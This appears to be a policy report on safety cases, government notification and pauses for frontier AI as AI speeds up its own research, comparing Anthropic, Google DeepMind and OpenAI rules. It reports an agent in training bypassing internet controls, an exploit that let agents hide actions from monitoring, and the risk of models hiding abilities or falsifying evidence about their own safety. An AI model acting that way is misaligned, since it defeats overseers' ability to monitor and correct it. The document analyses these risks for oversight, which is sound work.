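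By November OpenAI had put at least part of this into practice. In its account of safeguards by stage, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, reports that staff can use a model outside the sealed research environment only after it has gone through tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI also adds classifiers to block cyber misuse and help with biological weapons, with the same settings it uses for the public.

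OpenAI said in September that it was writing a framework to codify these practices, but does not appear to have published it. Without that text, outsiders can't tell which runs need a safety case, what the case must contain, or what would make OpenAI reject one.

| Developer | When the case is due | Harm it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | When a model crosses the research threshold | Misaligned goals |
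| Anthropic, version 3.4 | At the research threshold, as a recommendation that binds Anthropic only in certain competitive situations | Catastrophic harm through users, thieves, insiders or the AI itself |
| Google DeepMind, biology and cyber | Before external release | Severe misuse |
| Google DeepMind, research | Before external release or high-risk internal use | Severe harm linked to research ability, including misalignment and misuse |
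| OpenAI, September 2026 proposal | Before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues | Mainly misaligned behaviour during training |

### Must the case cover successors?

Anthropic worries about automated research partly because of its speed, but none of the three arguments it recommends requires a developer to show that safeguards will keep up. A company could honestly make all three about every model it has, even if its protections against the next biological threshold were months behind schedule.

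Limiting a safety case to the present model is defensible because nobody can test a future model, and a case about its abilities or goals would be mostly guesswork. Each successor could have its own case when it reaches a threshold.

Google DeepMind's rules require a biological safety case for a successor before external release, but by then the company has already trained the model. If the safeguards need nine months of work and the developer starts then, it has to hold the model back for most of a year or accept a weaker case. Meanwhile, someone could steal the weights. Writing the case at the research threshold would show earlier that the safeguards will not be ready in time. The developer would not have to predict what the successor will be like, because much of the case would concern the developer's own schedule, which it can document.

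Google DeepMind's wording would allow a safety case for automated research to cover harm in other domains. Its test for a proposed deployment is whether it has reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. If it deploys a model to automate research, and that research leads sooner to a model with dangerous biological capabilities, harm from the later model is arguably a result of the deployment. Google DeepMind also says that its assessment could take later improvements in capability into account. But it does not require this, and the considerations it suggests for a research case are how well the safeguards work, what the model tends to do and how severe related events have been, so an internal reviewer could approve a case that does not mention biology.

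OpenAI's proposals for shared standards are also mainly about controlling the model. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first capability limit to focus on whether developers can monitor their models, because OpenAI has found monitoring harder as capabilities grow. That would be a sensible first requirement, but a company could meet it while its biological safeguards fell behind.

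The misalignment case is still necessary because the other evidence depends on it. A model that sabotages research could weaken a biological filter or falsify a test of its successor. OpenAI's guidelines address one way this could happen. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or scoring other models' answers, so that they can remove its influence.

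The safety case required at the research threshold should therefore include both an argument about misalignment and an argument that the developer's biological and cyber safeguards will be ready for successor models.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer makes this top claim: no successor will reach the next biological threshold before its safeguards are ready. The threshold is Anthropic's for novel weapons, and "successor" includes unreleased models. The developer needs at least these subclaims:

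1. Distance: the best current model is at least 24 months from the threshold at the old pace of progress. The evidence would be automated biology tests, laboratory studies and expert judgement.
2. Pace: biological capability will improve no more than 1.9 times as fast as before. The evidence would be the trend in biology scores and an estimate of overall acceleration like METR's.
3. Build time: the safeguards will be finished in nine months. The evidence would be a staffed plan and the company's record on similar projects.
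4. Strength: the finished safeguards will stop well-resourced teams from misusing the model or stealing it. The evidence would be red-teaming and security tests.
5. Coverage: the developer will test every successor properly before anyone uses it widely. The evidence would be training records and the misalignment case.

Subclaims 1 to 3 fit together in one calculation. The safeguards will be ready in time if

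distance ÷ pace > build time

with distance measured in months of progress at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, the developer has 24 ÷ 1.9 = 12.6 months for nine months of work, which leaves 3.6 months to spare.

In the earlier example, the two biological thresholds were only twelve months apart. The safety case fails immediately at that distance because the developer would have 6.3 months. The table also shows the result for 1.5 and 2.8, the ends of METR's confidence interval.

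| Pace | Time left if the threshold is 12 months away | Time left if it is 24 months away | Minimum distance for nine months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 months | 24 months | 9 months |
| 1.5 times | 8 months | 16 months | 13.5 months |
| 1.9 times | 6.3 months | 12.6 months | 17.1 months |
| 2.8 times | 4.3 months | 8.6 months | 25.2 months |

Even with a distance of two years, the case fails at any pace above 2.67 (24 ÷ 9), and METR's interval includes higher values. The developer would have to use biological data to show that progress in biology is slower than the upper estimate for AI in general. That may well be true, for the reasons given earlier about laboratory work.

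The weakest subclaim is the one about distance from the threshold. At the normal rate of 9-fold growth a year, effective compute grows 81-fold in 24 months, so the developer is claiming that a model built with 81 times the effective compute of its current best would still fall short of the threshold. Anthropic could not confidently establish even a 6-fold margin in 2024, and directly testing for this threshold would be slow.

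Strengthening other parts of the case also can't make up for an error in the distance. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the other four subclaims and 60% confident in the distance. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 49% (0.95⁴ × 0.6). Certainty about the other four would raise that only to 60%. If one subclaim were wrong, the safeguards might still be ready in time, but the case would no longer support that conclusion.

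The developer could drop the distance subclaim by changing the top claim. It could promise that nobody will use a successor that has crossed the threshold until the safeguards are ready, instead of predicting when a successor will cross it. The developer would keep each new model in a sealed environment until the biological tests were complete. The argument would then depend on tests that can recognise a crossing and security that protects the weights in the meantime, both of which are easier to check than a forecast.

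This version holds the developer back more if the safeguards are late, because the developer has in effect agreed to wait. Its weakest subclaim would be that the company will keep its promise while rivals move ahead. Anthropic gave this competitive pressure as its reason for no longer promising absolute levels of safety regardless of what other developers do. I still expect this version to be more useful to reviewers, because a broken promise is easier to notice than a bad forecast.

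A cyber case would need a different top claim, because none of the three companies defines a cyber level above the one Astra has already reached. The developer would have to name a harm, such as a small group being able to shut down a power grid. Distance would be easier to estimate, since cyber tests are quick, but build time would be harder, because part of the protection comes from other organisations fixing their own software.

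A flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, shows how slow those repairs can be. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the flaw while its agents tested the company's defences during the September pause. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but did not release a new version then, so users remained exposed for about seven more months. A cyber safety case would be far too optimistic if it counted a flaw as repaired when someone wrote the correction.

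### Evidence from the models under judgement

Anthropic itself raises the most serious objection to safety cases at this threshold. It warns that AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety, so a developer would have to consider whether much of its key evidence is suspect.

In the worked case, such manipulation would probably make the developer overconfident. The model could hide its biological skill, which would make the threshold look further away, or overstate progress on a filter, which would make the build time look shorter. Laboratory trials protect only partly against this, because the people doing the physical work rely on the model's advice, and the model could give them worse advice than it would give an attacker.

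One reply is to use evidence that holds even if the model is dishonest. Anthropic says an early safety case on sabotage can rest heavily on what models cannot do. This argument weakens as models improve, and most of it no longer applies to a model that can automate research. The developer then has to rely on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how its models tend to behave.

OpenAI's September guidelines include several ways to protect such evidence. According to The Indian Express, they cover storing records of agents' work so that nobody can edit them, tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning away from automated graders. If a grader rewarded or penalised the reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that looked harmless.

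Researchers can also separately test the assumptions behind the evidence. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an assessment that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is carrying out at OpenAI to complement the company's safety cases. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it in internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. These would make good subclaims for the misalignment part of a safety case.

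There is some evidence against the last of them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, mention a drop, which Korbak investigated while at OpenAI, in how well people can monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models. The monitoring software can fail too. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A safety case that cited complete monitoring before that discovery would have rested on a false subclaim.

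A developer can reduce its dependence on the newest model by having people, or an older and weaker model, check samples of its work. This doesn't scale well, because people can read only a small part of what thousands of agents produce, and a weaker model may miss what a stronger one hides. But a biological safety case has only a few crucial results, so the developer could have people run the most important tests from start to finish, even if AI wrote most of the remaining analysis.

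### Cases that go stale

A safety case describes the world at one point in time, so it goes out of date sooner when research speeds up. Research also continues while the case is being written and reviewed. If research moves at 1.9 times its earlier pace, a case that takes two months to prepare would miss almost as much progress as four months used to bring.

If the pace in the worked case rises from 1.9 to 3 just after the case takes effect, the threshold will be eight months away and the safeguards will still need nine. If the developer reviews the case after six months, it will have two months left for three months of work. If it checks monthly, it will find the problem with seven months left for eight months of work, and could probably recover by adding staff.

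Fixed review dates are therefore not enough. The developer should use the case's subclaims to define when it lapses. This case would lapse if the estimated pace exceeded 2.67, if a model scored above a set level on the biology tests, if the work on safeguards fell more than 3.6 months behind, or if the developer found that it had failed to test a successor. Because the margins interact, a smaller delay combined with a smaller rise in pace could also make the case lapse, so the developer would have to redo the division each month.

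The three companies only partly do this. Google DeepMind says it may update a case after monitoring released models, including after incidents, and sends material changes back for review, but it doesn't list faster research as a reason for an update. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with the precautions described in a Risk Report, or to track and report the deviations. That covers changes in Anthropic's behaviour but not in the pace of progress. OpenAI's proposal is better suited to faster progress, since a developer would need documentation before each frontier run continued and would have to renew it as training went on.

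A lapse condition also needs somebody to act on it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI bypassed the controls on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, which would have invalidated any argument that the environment was sealed. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the run took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It also proposes pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, according to IT之家.

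Nothing comparable exists for the conditions in the worked case. Software can detect a connection to the internet, but a rise in the pace of biological progress has to be estimated, and people will dispute the estimate. The developer should decide in advance who makes the estimate and what stops if it is too high. In this example, the natural choice is to stop giving additional staff access to new models, which is quick to do and easy to reverse.

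### Developers approving their own cases

At all three companies, insiders decide whether a case is good enough. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve its Risk Reports. If a report relies heavily on an argument from marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function" inside the company.

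OpenAI's September guidelines are stricter on paper. IT之家 reports that several senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and that each should be able to veto the run. The leaders in charge of a run would also be responsible for its safety case, and the company would consider this in their performance reviews.

If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, and their errors were independent, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one noticed it. But they would read the same evidence, work for the same company and know what the company would lose by delaying. If they all tended to miss the same flaws, the second and third vetoes would add almost nothing. In November, OpenAI described the wider oversight more loosely, saying that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions and that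 a board committee may oversee them.

The people who write or criticise a case also depend on the company for their jobs. Early in October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Wang had co-led its safety case programme. Korbak and colleagues wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outside experts as they used to. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's reply that it dismissed them for violating its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

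Outsiders can't settle that dispute from the two statements. But a safety case relies on colleagues looking hard for its flaws. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, they may look less hard if they are unsure what they can say or to whom.

Developers can reasonably answer part of this objection. They know their systems best, much of the evidence is too sensitive to publish, and a written argument is easier to challenge than an unrecorded decision. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can notice a false subclaim that two executives missed. Readers can also hold a company to its written claims. If it claimed in March that biological safeguards would be ready in December, they can check in December whether the safeguards are ready.

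This helps less when everyone inside the company underestimates the risk. METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim about automated research, even though the argument had already passed internal approval. Anthropic says that third parties would probably be best placed to decide which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. Until third parties take on that role, a developer could at least have people with no part in building the next model approve the distance and pace subclaims, since a team in a hurry has the most reason to bias those estimates.

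## Notifying governments and outside reviewers

A safety case covers only the precautions a developer controls. Governments, hospitals and other companies control many of the defences against biological weapons and cyberattacks, and they can't prepare for faster progress unless someone tells them about it.

### Defences outside the developer's control

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. This screening works whichever model the customer used, whereas a developer's filter stops only the developer's own users. If one would-be attacker in ten got past the filter, and screening stopped half of those who then tried to order the DNA, one in twenty would get past both. Screening would still stop half of the attackers who used a stolen, unfiltered copy of the model.

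Governments can also press the operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems to install security updates faster. An AI company can find a flaw like the one in Brotli, but it can't repair every system that uses the software. Health agencies can stockpile protective equipment and test wastewater for unfamiliar viruses, which would reveal an outbreak sooner.

Faster AI research leaves less time for all of this. In the worked safety case, the next biological threshold is 24 months away at the old pace of progress, or 12.6 months at 1.9 times that pace. If a government needs ten months to extend DNA screening to suppliers that don't yet do it, it has to hear about the acceleration within 2.6 months of its start. If it heard only after a delay like the thirteen months before Anthropic's declaration, a model could reach the biological threshold first.

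The actual situation may be better, because nobody knows the distance to the threshold and the pace at Anthropic probably rose gradually. But a government that isn't told until a developer has confirmed a crossing will often have too little time left.

### What to put in a notice, and when to send it

An agency needs to know how much time it has and what to prepare for. A useful notice would contain:

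- the estimated pace of AI progress, with a range, and how much of the acceleration AI has probably caused
- the most likely and the earliest plausible dates for the next biological and cyber thresholds
- the relevant abilities of the developer's best unreleased model, and roughly how many people can use it
- any safeguards that the developer expects to finish late
- the steps that the developer thinks the agency should take

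The earliest plausible date matters because an agency that plans around the central estimate can easily be late. In the worked case, the top of METR's range leaves the agency four months less time than METR's central figure does.

A developer could send a short notice as soon as it can no longer rule out a crossing, then a fuller one a few weeks later. It could also choose in advance a number that would trigger the notice, such as an estimated pace of 1.5 times the earlier rate. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5 nearly seven weeks before Anthropic's declaration. By METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures in August implied 1.97, so a notice based on them could have gone out at least ten weeks before the declaration. Ten weeks is too short to extend DNA screening, but long enough for an agency to check its stocks and warn the operators of critical systems.

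Early notices will sometimes be wrong, but this is tolerable because a false alarm creates some planning work for an agency, and the developer can withdraw the notice if the pace of progress drops. The greater danger is that officials will stop reading notices that come too often, which is a reason to set the threshold high enough that progress in an ordinary good year doesn't reach it.

### What the three companies promise

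Google DeepMind says it "aims" to share information with government authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety. It must also judge that sharing would make frontier AI safer. The information may include the model's relevant characteristics, evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality and commercial considerations.

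Crossing a research threshold would rarely meet these conditions. If Google DeepMind reached its acceleration level and judged its security and other safeguards adequate, the risk would no longer be unmitigated, and the company would have no reason under this provision to tell anyone. Yet its models would still be approaching the next biological threshold faster than governments expected. The suggested contents also leave out the pace of progress and any forecast for future models, which an agency would need most.

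Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, made a firmer commitment to notify a relevant US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the company's basic set. The lower research threshold, automating the work of an entry-level researcher, required the stricter ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic would therefore have had to notify the government about a model that crossed it, regardless of the model's skill in biology. Anthropic also expected that if it kept training a model or released it only to a few users, it would probably share evaluation details with the government instead of publishing a summary.

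Version 3.4 contains neither provision. The loss is limited because Anthropic switched on ASL-3 protections in May 2025 for biological reasons. Once all its best models needed them, the government would have learned little about research automation from another notice. The old promise also specified no deadline or contents for the notice. Officials can instead read Anthropic's public 30-day analyses of internal models.

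In version 3.4, Anthropic promises that at its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, it will identify the most worrying routes to an attack, write policy recommendations for detecting and responding to them early, and share both with policymakers. This is close to what a cross-domain trigger needs, but the work starts too late. A government that needed ten months to act on the recommendations would not be ready until ten months after a model reached the threshold. Anthropic could start the same work at the research threshold with little difficulty, since it involves analysis and writing and restricts nobody.

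OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements, so a voluntary promise to give notice would belong there, but Version 2 doesn't include one. In it, OpenAI promises to publish test results for major releases, and to use outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. Neither promise covers a model used only inside the company, even if the model reaches the High or Critical threshold.

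OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers reporting to authorities only after incidents. The company checks whether the law requires it to report an incident, or whether other outreach is advisable, and then reports by the required deadline. It "may" also ask outside experts to help assess a model or its safeguards.

### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

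Anthropic has the most detailed rules for outside review. At least one external reviewer must assess a Risk Report if it covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research automation threshold and its public version is significantly redacted. Redactions are significant if they prevent a reader of the public version from meaningfully judging whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report meets this test. The Trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, regardless of what the models it covers can do.

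Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. The people doing the review, and anyone above them in their organisation, must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. The organisation itself must also have no financial interest in Anthropic. The Trust has to approve the choice of reviewer.

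The rule on candour is looser. Anthropic's example of unsuitable reviewers is teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A group that earned 80% of its income from AI developers would not fit that description, though it would have a strong reason to avoid offending them.

Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It redacts the report only where the law requires it or where necessary to protect its legal rights. The reviewer comments on the reasoning, any disagreements, how to reduce the risk further and whether the redactions were justified. The reviewer must keep confidential details secret but is otherwise free to criticise the company.

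By then, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Public comments could come as late as 37 days after the board receives it. At 1.9 times the old pace, that is enough time for about ten weeks of progress at the old pace. Anthropic says it will try to schedule the outside review before the board's.

Thirty days may also be too short for a good review. METR's investigation of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and its review of the August Risk Report appeared more than two months after the report. A reviewer could publish a short opinion on the most urgent points within 30 days and finish the rest later.

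The rule's wording leaves a more important gap. The rule applies only if Anthropic concludes that a particular model has crossed the threshold, but one of the two ways to cross it depends on the company's overall pace of progress. Anthropic based its November declaration on models it had yet to build, so the rule, read literally, might not yet require a review. Anthropic goes further in its summary of its plans for the research threshold, where it promises Risk Reports subject to external review and doesn't mention redaction, but it says in a footnote that the summary adds no separate commitments.

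METR's 2026 reviews show that outside reviewers can add useful detail to a company's public statements. Without METR's figure of 1.97 for August, the public would have had only Anthropic's statement that the acceleration was below two. A biosecurity official would plan very differently for 1.97 than for 1.2, though both are below two. Neither review resulted from a declared crossing, so Anthropic can arrange useful reviews before its own rule requires them.

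### What the law requires

California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish frameworks that explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

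This is the closest equivalent in current law to the notice described above, and it goes to an emergency-preparedness agency. But the statute limits catastrophic risk to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model also has to contribute in a specified way, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Faster research is not one of the specified ways, so a developer would have to mention it only if its assessment treated the acceleration as a route to one of those harms. The summary might arrive up to three months later.

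SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A company would not have to report an incident just because its models had doubled the pace of its research.

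OpenAI seems to read the duty on internal use narrowly. It says its governance framework covers internal models "in some cases", for risks from models getting around oversight. The statute lists that risk as one example of what a developer must assess, so the duty arguably also covers a model that stays under control while helping to create a much more dangerous successor.

OpenAI places self-improvement under loss of control and sorts those risks into three tiers by what a model can do. At the highest tier, a model outperforms top experts on most complex projects and can hide from monitoring. None of the tiers depends on the pace of research, so OpenAI's models could double that pace without changing tier.

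The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's criterion for systemic risk, which normally depends on training compute. This deadline can fall before training ends. The Commission then knows that a large model is coming, but a large model may be no better at research than its predecessor, and better algorithms can speed up progress with no change in compute.

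Signatories of the Code send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they put it on the European market. A company could use a model internally to speed up research for months before that report is due. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider when identifying risks, but sets no threshold for it. Signatories must report a serious incident within two days if it severely disrupts critical infrastructure, and within at most 15 days for other kinds of serious incident.

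A less noticed requirement of the Code may be more useful. Each signatory's framework must estimate when the developer expects to build a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far. If research sped up, a developer estimating honestly would give earlier dates for biology or cyberattack. The AI Office could ask signatories to update these dates whenever their estimated pace of research rose by half. This would give it most of the information a useful notice should contain, without any new law.

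The rules on updating model reports are a weaker basis for notice. OpenAI says it will decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update under European rules. It won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. If a new generation arrived every four weeks, the pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement, that exception could apply almost permanently. Each new model would have its own report, but OpenAI wouldn't have to explain how quickly one had followed another.

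New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California usually allows 15 days, but in both states the duty to report begins with an incident.

| Source | What leads to notice or review | Who learns of it | Is a research crossing enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | A model needs more than basic protections | US government | Yes |
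| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and is significantly redacted | Outside reviewer, then the public | Only with significant redactions |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | A model at a critical level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | Government authorities, as an aim | No |
| OpenAI, governance framework | A reportable incident | Authorities named in law | No |
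| California, SB 53 | An assessment of risk from internal use, or a critical incident | Office of Emergency Services | No, but the next summary may mention it |
| EU Code of Practice | A model goes on the market, or a serious incident occurs | AI Office | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety incident | New York State | No |

None of these laws requires a developer to send a separate notice just because it has crossed its research automation threshold. Anthropic may have told officials privately about its own crossing, but a health agency that has half as much time as it thought should hear that directly, rather than having to find it in a share prospectus.

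### Proposals since September 2026

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements, protocols for reporting incidents, and a way to fit national and international standards together. Business Today quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", and that whether to proceed should depend on human control and informed democratic choices. People can hardly make an informed choice about an acceleration they learn of a year late, so this position implies some form of early public notice.

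Common measurements would make companies' notices comparable. While their thresholds differ so much, an agency that received only Anthropic's notice might wrongly conclude that Anthropic alone was the problem. A shared measure could also cover human oversight, for example by counting research jobs completed without anyone checking them. If that count passed an agreed level, a review could begin immediately, even if experts still disagreed about the pace of progress.

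OpenAI has since published its perplexity figures as a step towards a shared measure. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to agree on such measures and on the monitoring improvements needed before each new threshold, Anews reports. But according to InfoCom, the company's proposal of 30 November leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. No agency is yet required to collect the figures or act on them.

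Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that the White House accord of September encouraged similar steps across the industry. Apollo Research is assessing models at OpenAI for deceptive behaviour, but this work concerns what models might do, and a biosecurity agency could not learn from it how soon the next threshold could arrive.

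Embedded evaluators could notice an acceleration before the company declared one, as METR came close to doing in the summer. But if an evaluator must keep the figures confidential and the company has not yet reached a conclusion, the government learns nothing. Each contract could allow the evaluator to send a named agency a short notice with the pace estimate and no technical details, even if the company disagreed, and the company could attach its objections.

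Amodei's essay of 30 November also outlines possible legislation. Existing rules mostly cover commercially released models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he wants mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent tests backed by government power to block unsafe models. State agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests, according to InfoCom. The remaining proposals would legally require embedded evaluators and limit the pace of development.

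An assessment before a model is used internally would come early enough to help in other risk domains, because successor models appear inside the company first. Its usefulness as notice would depend on who received it and whether it had to include a forecast for biology and cyberattacks. Anthropic says it has begun assessing risks when it trains and uses models internally, so it could add such a forecast now.

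Congress has not adopted any of this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American legislation has largely stalled, although Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and their leaders have called for a bill. The White House may resist one. For at least several months, notification in the United States will depend mainly on California's quarterly summaries and on what companies choose to disclose.

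### Leaks, trade secrets and understaffed agencies

The more people read a sensitive document, the more likely it is to leak. If each reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the risk is about 5% with five readers and about 39% with fifty. Government networks are also obvious targets for foreign spies, who could steal every company's notice at once.

This is a good argument against sending technical details to many agencies, but a notice doesn't need them. Someone who stole the notice would learn that progress had doubled and that a biological threshold might be a year away, but not how to build anything. At least 200 Anthropic employees already read the company's unredacted Risk Reports, so ten more readers would add little danger. A developer could send the short notice widely and keep the supporting evidence for a few officials with secure facilities.

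Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. An estimate of the pace may reveal how far ahead a developer is. News of a crossing could also move a listed company's share price, so officials who received it would need rules against trading on it. But competitors could learn more from what companies have already published, such as Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude leads and OpenAI's perplexity figures. SB 53 also exempts the summaries and incident reports that companies send to the state from California's public records law.

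The objection that governments lack the people to act is harder to answer. If an agency has no budget for more waste-water testing, a developer's notice won't enable it to buy any. Few officials could check a claim about effective compute, and a developer might treat the notice as proof that it had done its duty, even if nothing else happened.

Most of the work in biology and cybersecurity doesn't require expertise in AI, however. A health agency needs a range of dates and a description of the threat, and bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute can judge whether the dates are plausible. Governments should also decide in advance how to respond to a notice, because a government without a plan will probably waste the warning. At an estimated pace of 1.5, for example, the health agency might check its stocks and draft an order extending DNA screening, and at 2 it might issue the order.

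Notifying one government is also not enough, because DNA suppliers and software users are all over the world. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence. Until they do, a developer could send the same short notice to the government of each country where it has major operations, though every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

### Could a notice speed up a race?

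Notifying others of an acceleration might encourage more of it. A rival that learned of Anthropic's pace could move staff from safety to research to catch up. A government might try to exploit the lead, or decide that caution would let another country take it. InfoCom reports that President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules.

The danger of a confidential notice depends on how much it would add to what is already public. In Anthropic's case it would add very little, because its prospectus and METR's report were both public by mid-November. The objection is stronger for the earlier notices recommended here, which would go out before rivals knew anything. Sending those notices to health and cybersecurity agencies first, and asking for defences that work against any attacker, would make them less useful as an argument for racing.

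Notifying an agency can also make companies more willing to be careful. OpenAI has complained that it makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on evidence about competitors that it can rarely obtain on its own. An agency that received notices from every developer could confirm that the others had met an agreed standard, without revealing their secrets.

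Notification also matters between countries, because surprising another government may be more dangerous than warning it. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. But like the state laws, an incident hotline would not cover a sharp acceleration in AI research in which nothing had yet gone wrong, unless the two governments agreed to include it.

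## Pausing or slowing development

Testing, safeguards, safety cases and notices help people make better use of the time before the next threshold. A pause is the only one of the five responses that adds to that time, because it slows progress. It adds time in every risk domain at once, including those where nobody has noticed a danger yet.

### How long the delay has to be

In the earlier example, two biological thresholds are twelve months apart at the old pace and the safeguards for the higher one take nine months to build. If the developer starts building immediately, the delay it needs is:

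delay = build time − (gap at the old pace ÷ speed-up)

At twice the old pace, the 12-month gap shrinks to six months, so the developer has to delay reaching the higher threshold by three months (9 − 12 ÷ 2). If the formula gives a negative number, no delay is necessary.

| Pace of progress | Gap between the thresholds | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 12 months | None |
| 1.5 times | 8 months | 1 month |
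| 1.9 times (METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 6.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2.8 times | 4.3 months | 4.7 months |
| 5 times (OpenAI's lagging indicator) | 2.4 months | 6.6 months |

Every month the developer loses before it starts building adds a month to the delay.

Instead of stopping completely, the developer could hold progress to 1.33 times the old pace (12 ÷ 9) for the whole nine months, and the safeguards would be ready on the same day. Slowing down early is safer than running at full speed and then stopping, because the developer doesn't have to recognise the last safe moment to stop. But outsiders can check more easily whether a training run has stopped than whether research is moving at two-thirds of full speed.

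The calculation assumes that work on safeguards continues during the pause. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. A long pause of that kind would delay anyone who needed those models to test a biological filter. A pause meant to help other domains should therefore let safety staff keep using the models in a sealed environment.

Delaying a training run also gains less time than the length of the delay suggests. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, algorithms improve threefold a year, or about 13% in six weeks. If they improved ninefold a year, the six-week gain would be about 29%. If a company postpones a training run by six weeks but its researchers keep working, the run will start with better methods and perhaps more chips. The model will arrive later but may be more capable than originally planned.

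Rivals further limit the benefit of a pause. If the leading company stops for three months and its nearest rival is two months behind, the rival will probably reach the next biological threshold only two months later than the leader would have. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On those figures, a three-month stop by one company could easily outlast its lead. A joint three-month stop by all the American companies would fit within their lead over Chinese models, but the 6.6-month stop needed at the fivefold pace might not.

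### What would oblige each developer to stop

OpenAI has the clearest rule. If a model reaches Critical self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same rule applies to Critical capability in biology and cybersecurity. A model that reaches only High self-improvement does not require a halt.

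Specifying safeguards is much quicker than building them. In the example, OpenAI might write a standard in a few weeks and still have most of nine months' work left. A separate passage partly addresses this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce a Critical model's risks during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The main risk OpenAI describes at this threshold is that new dangers will emerge faster than it can identify and reduce them. Safeguards against that should arguably include being ready for the next biological and cyber thresholds, but OpenAI doesn't say so. Its table also doesn't specify whether the halt covers only the model that crossed the threshold or also the use of that model to build others.

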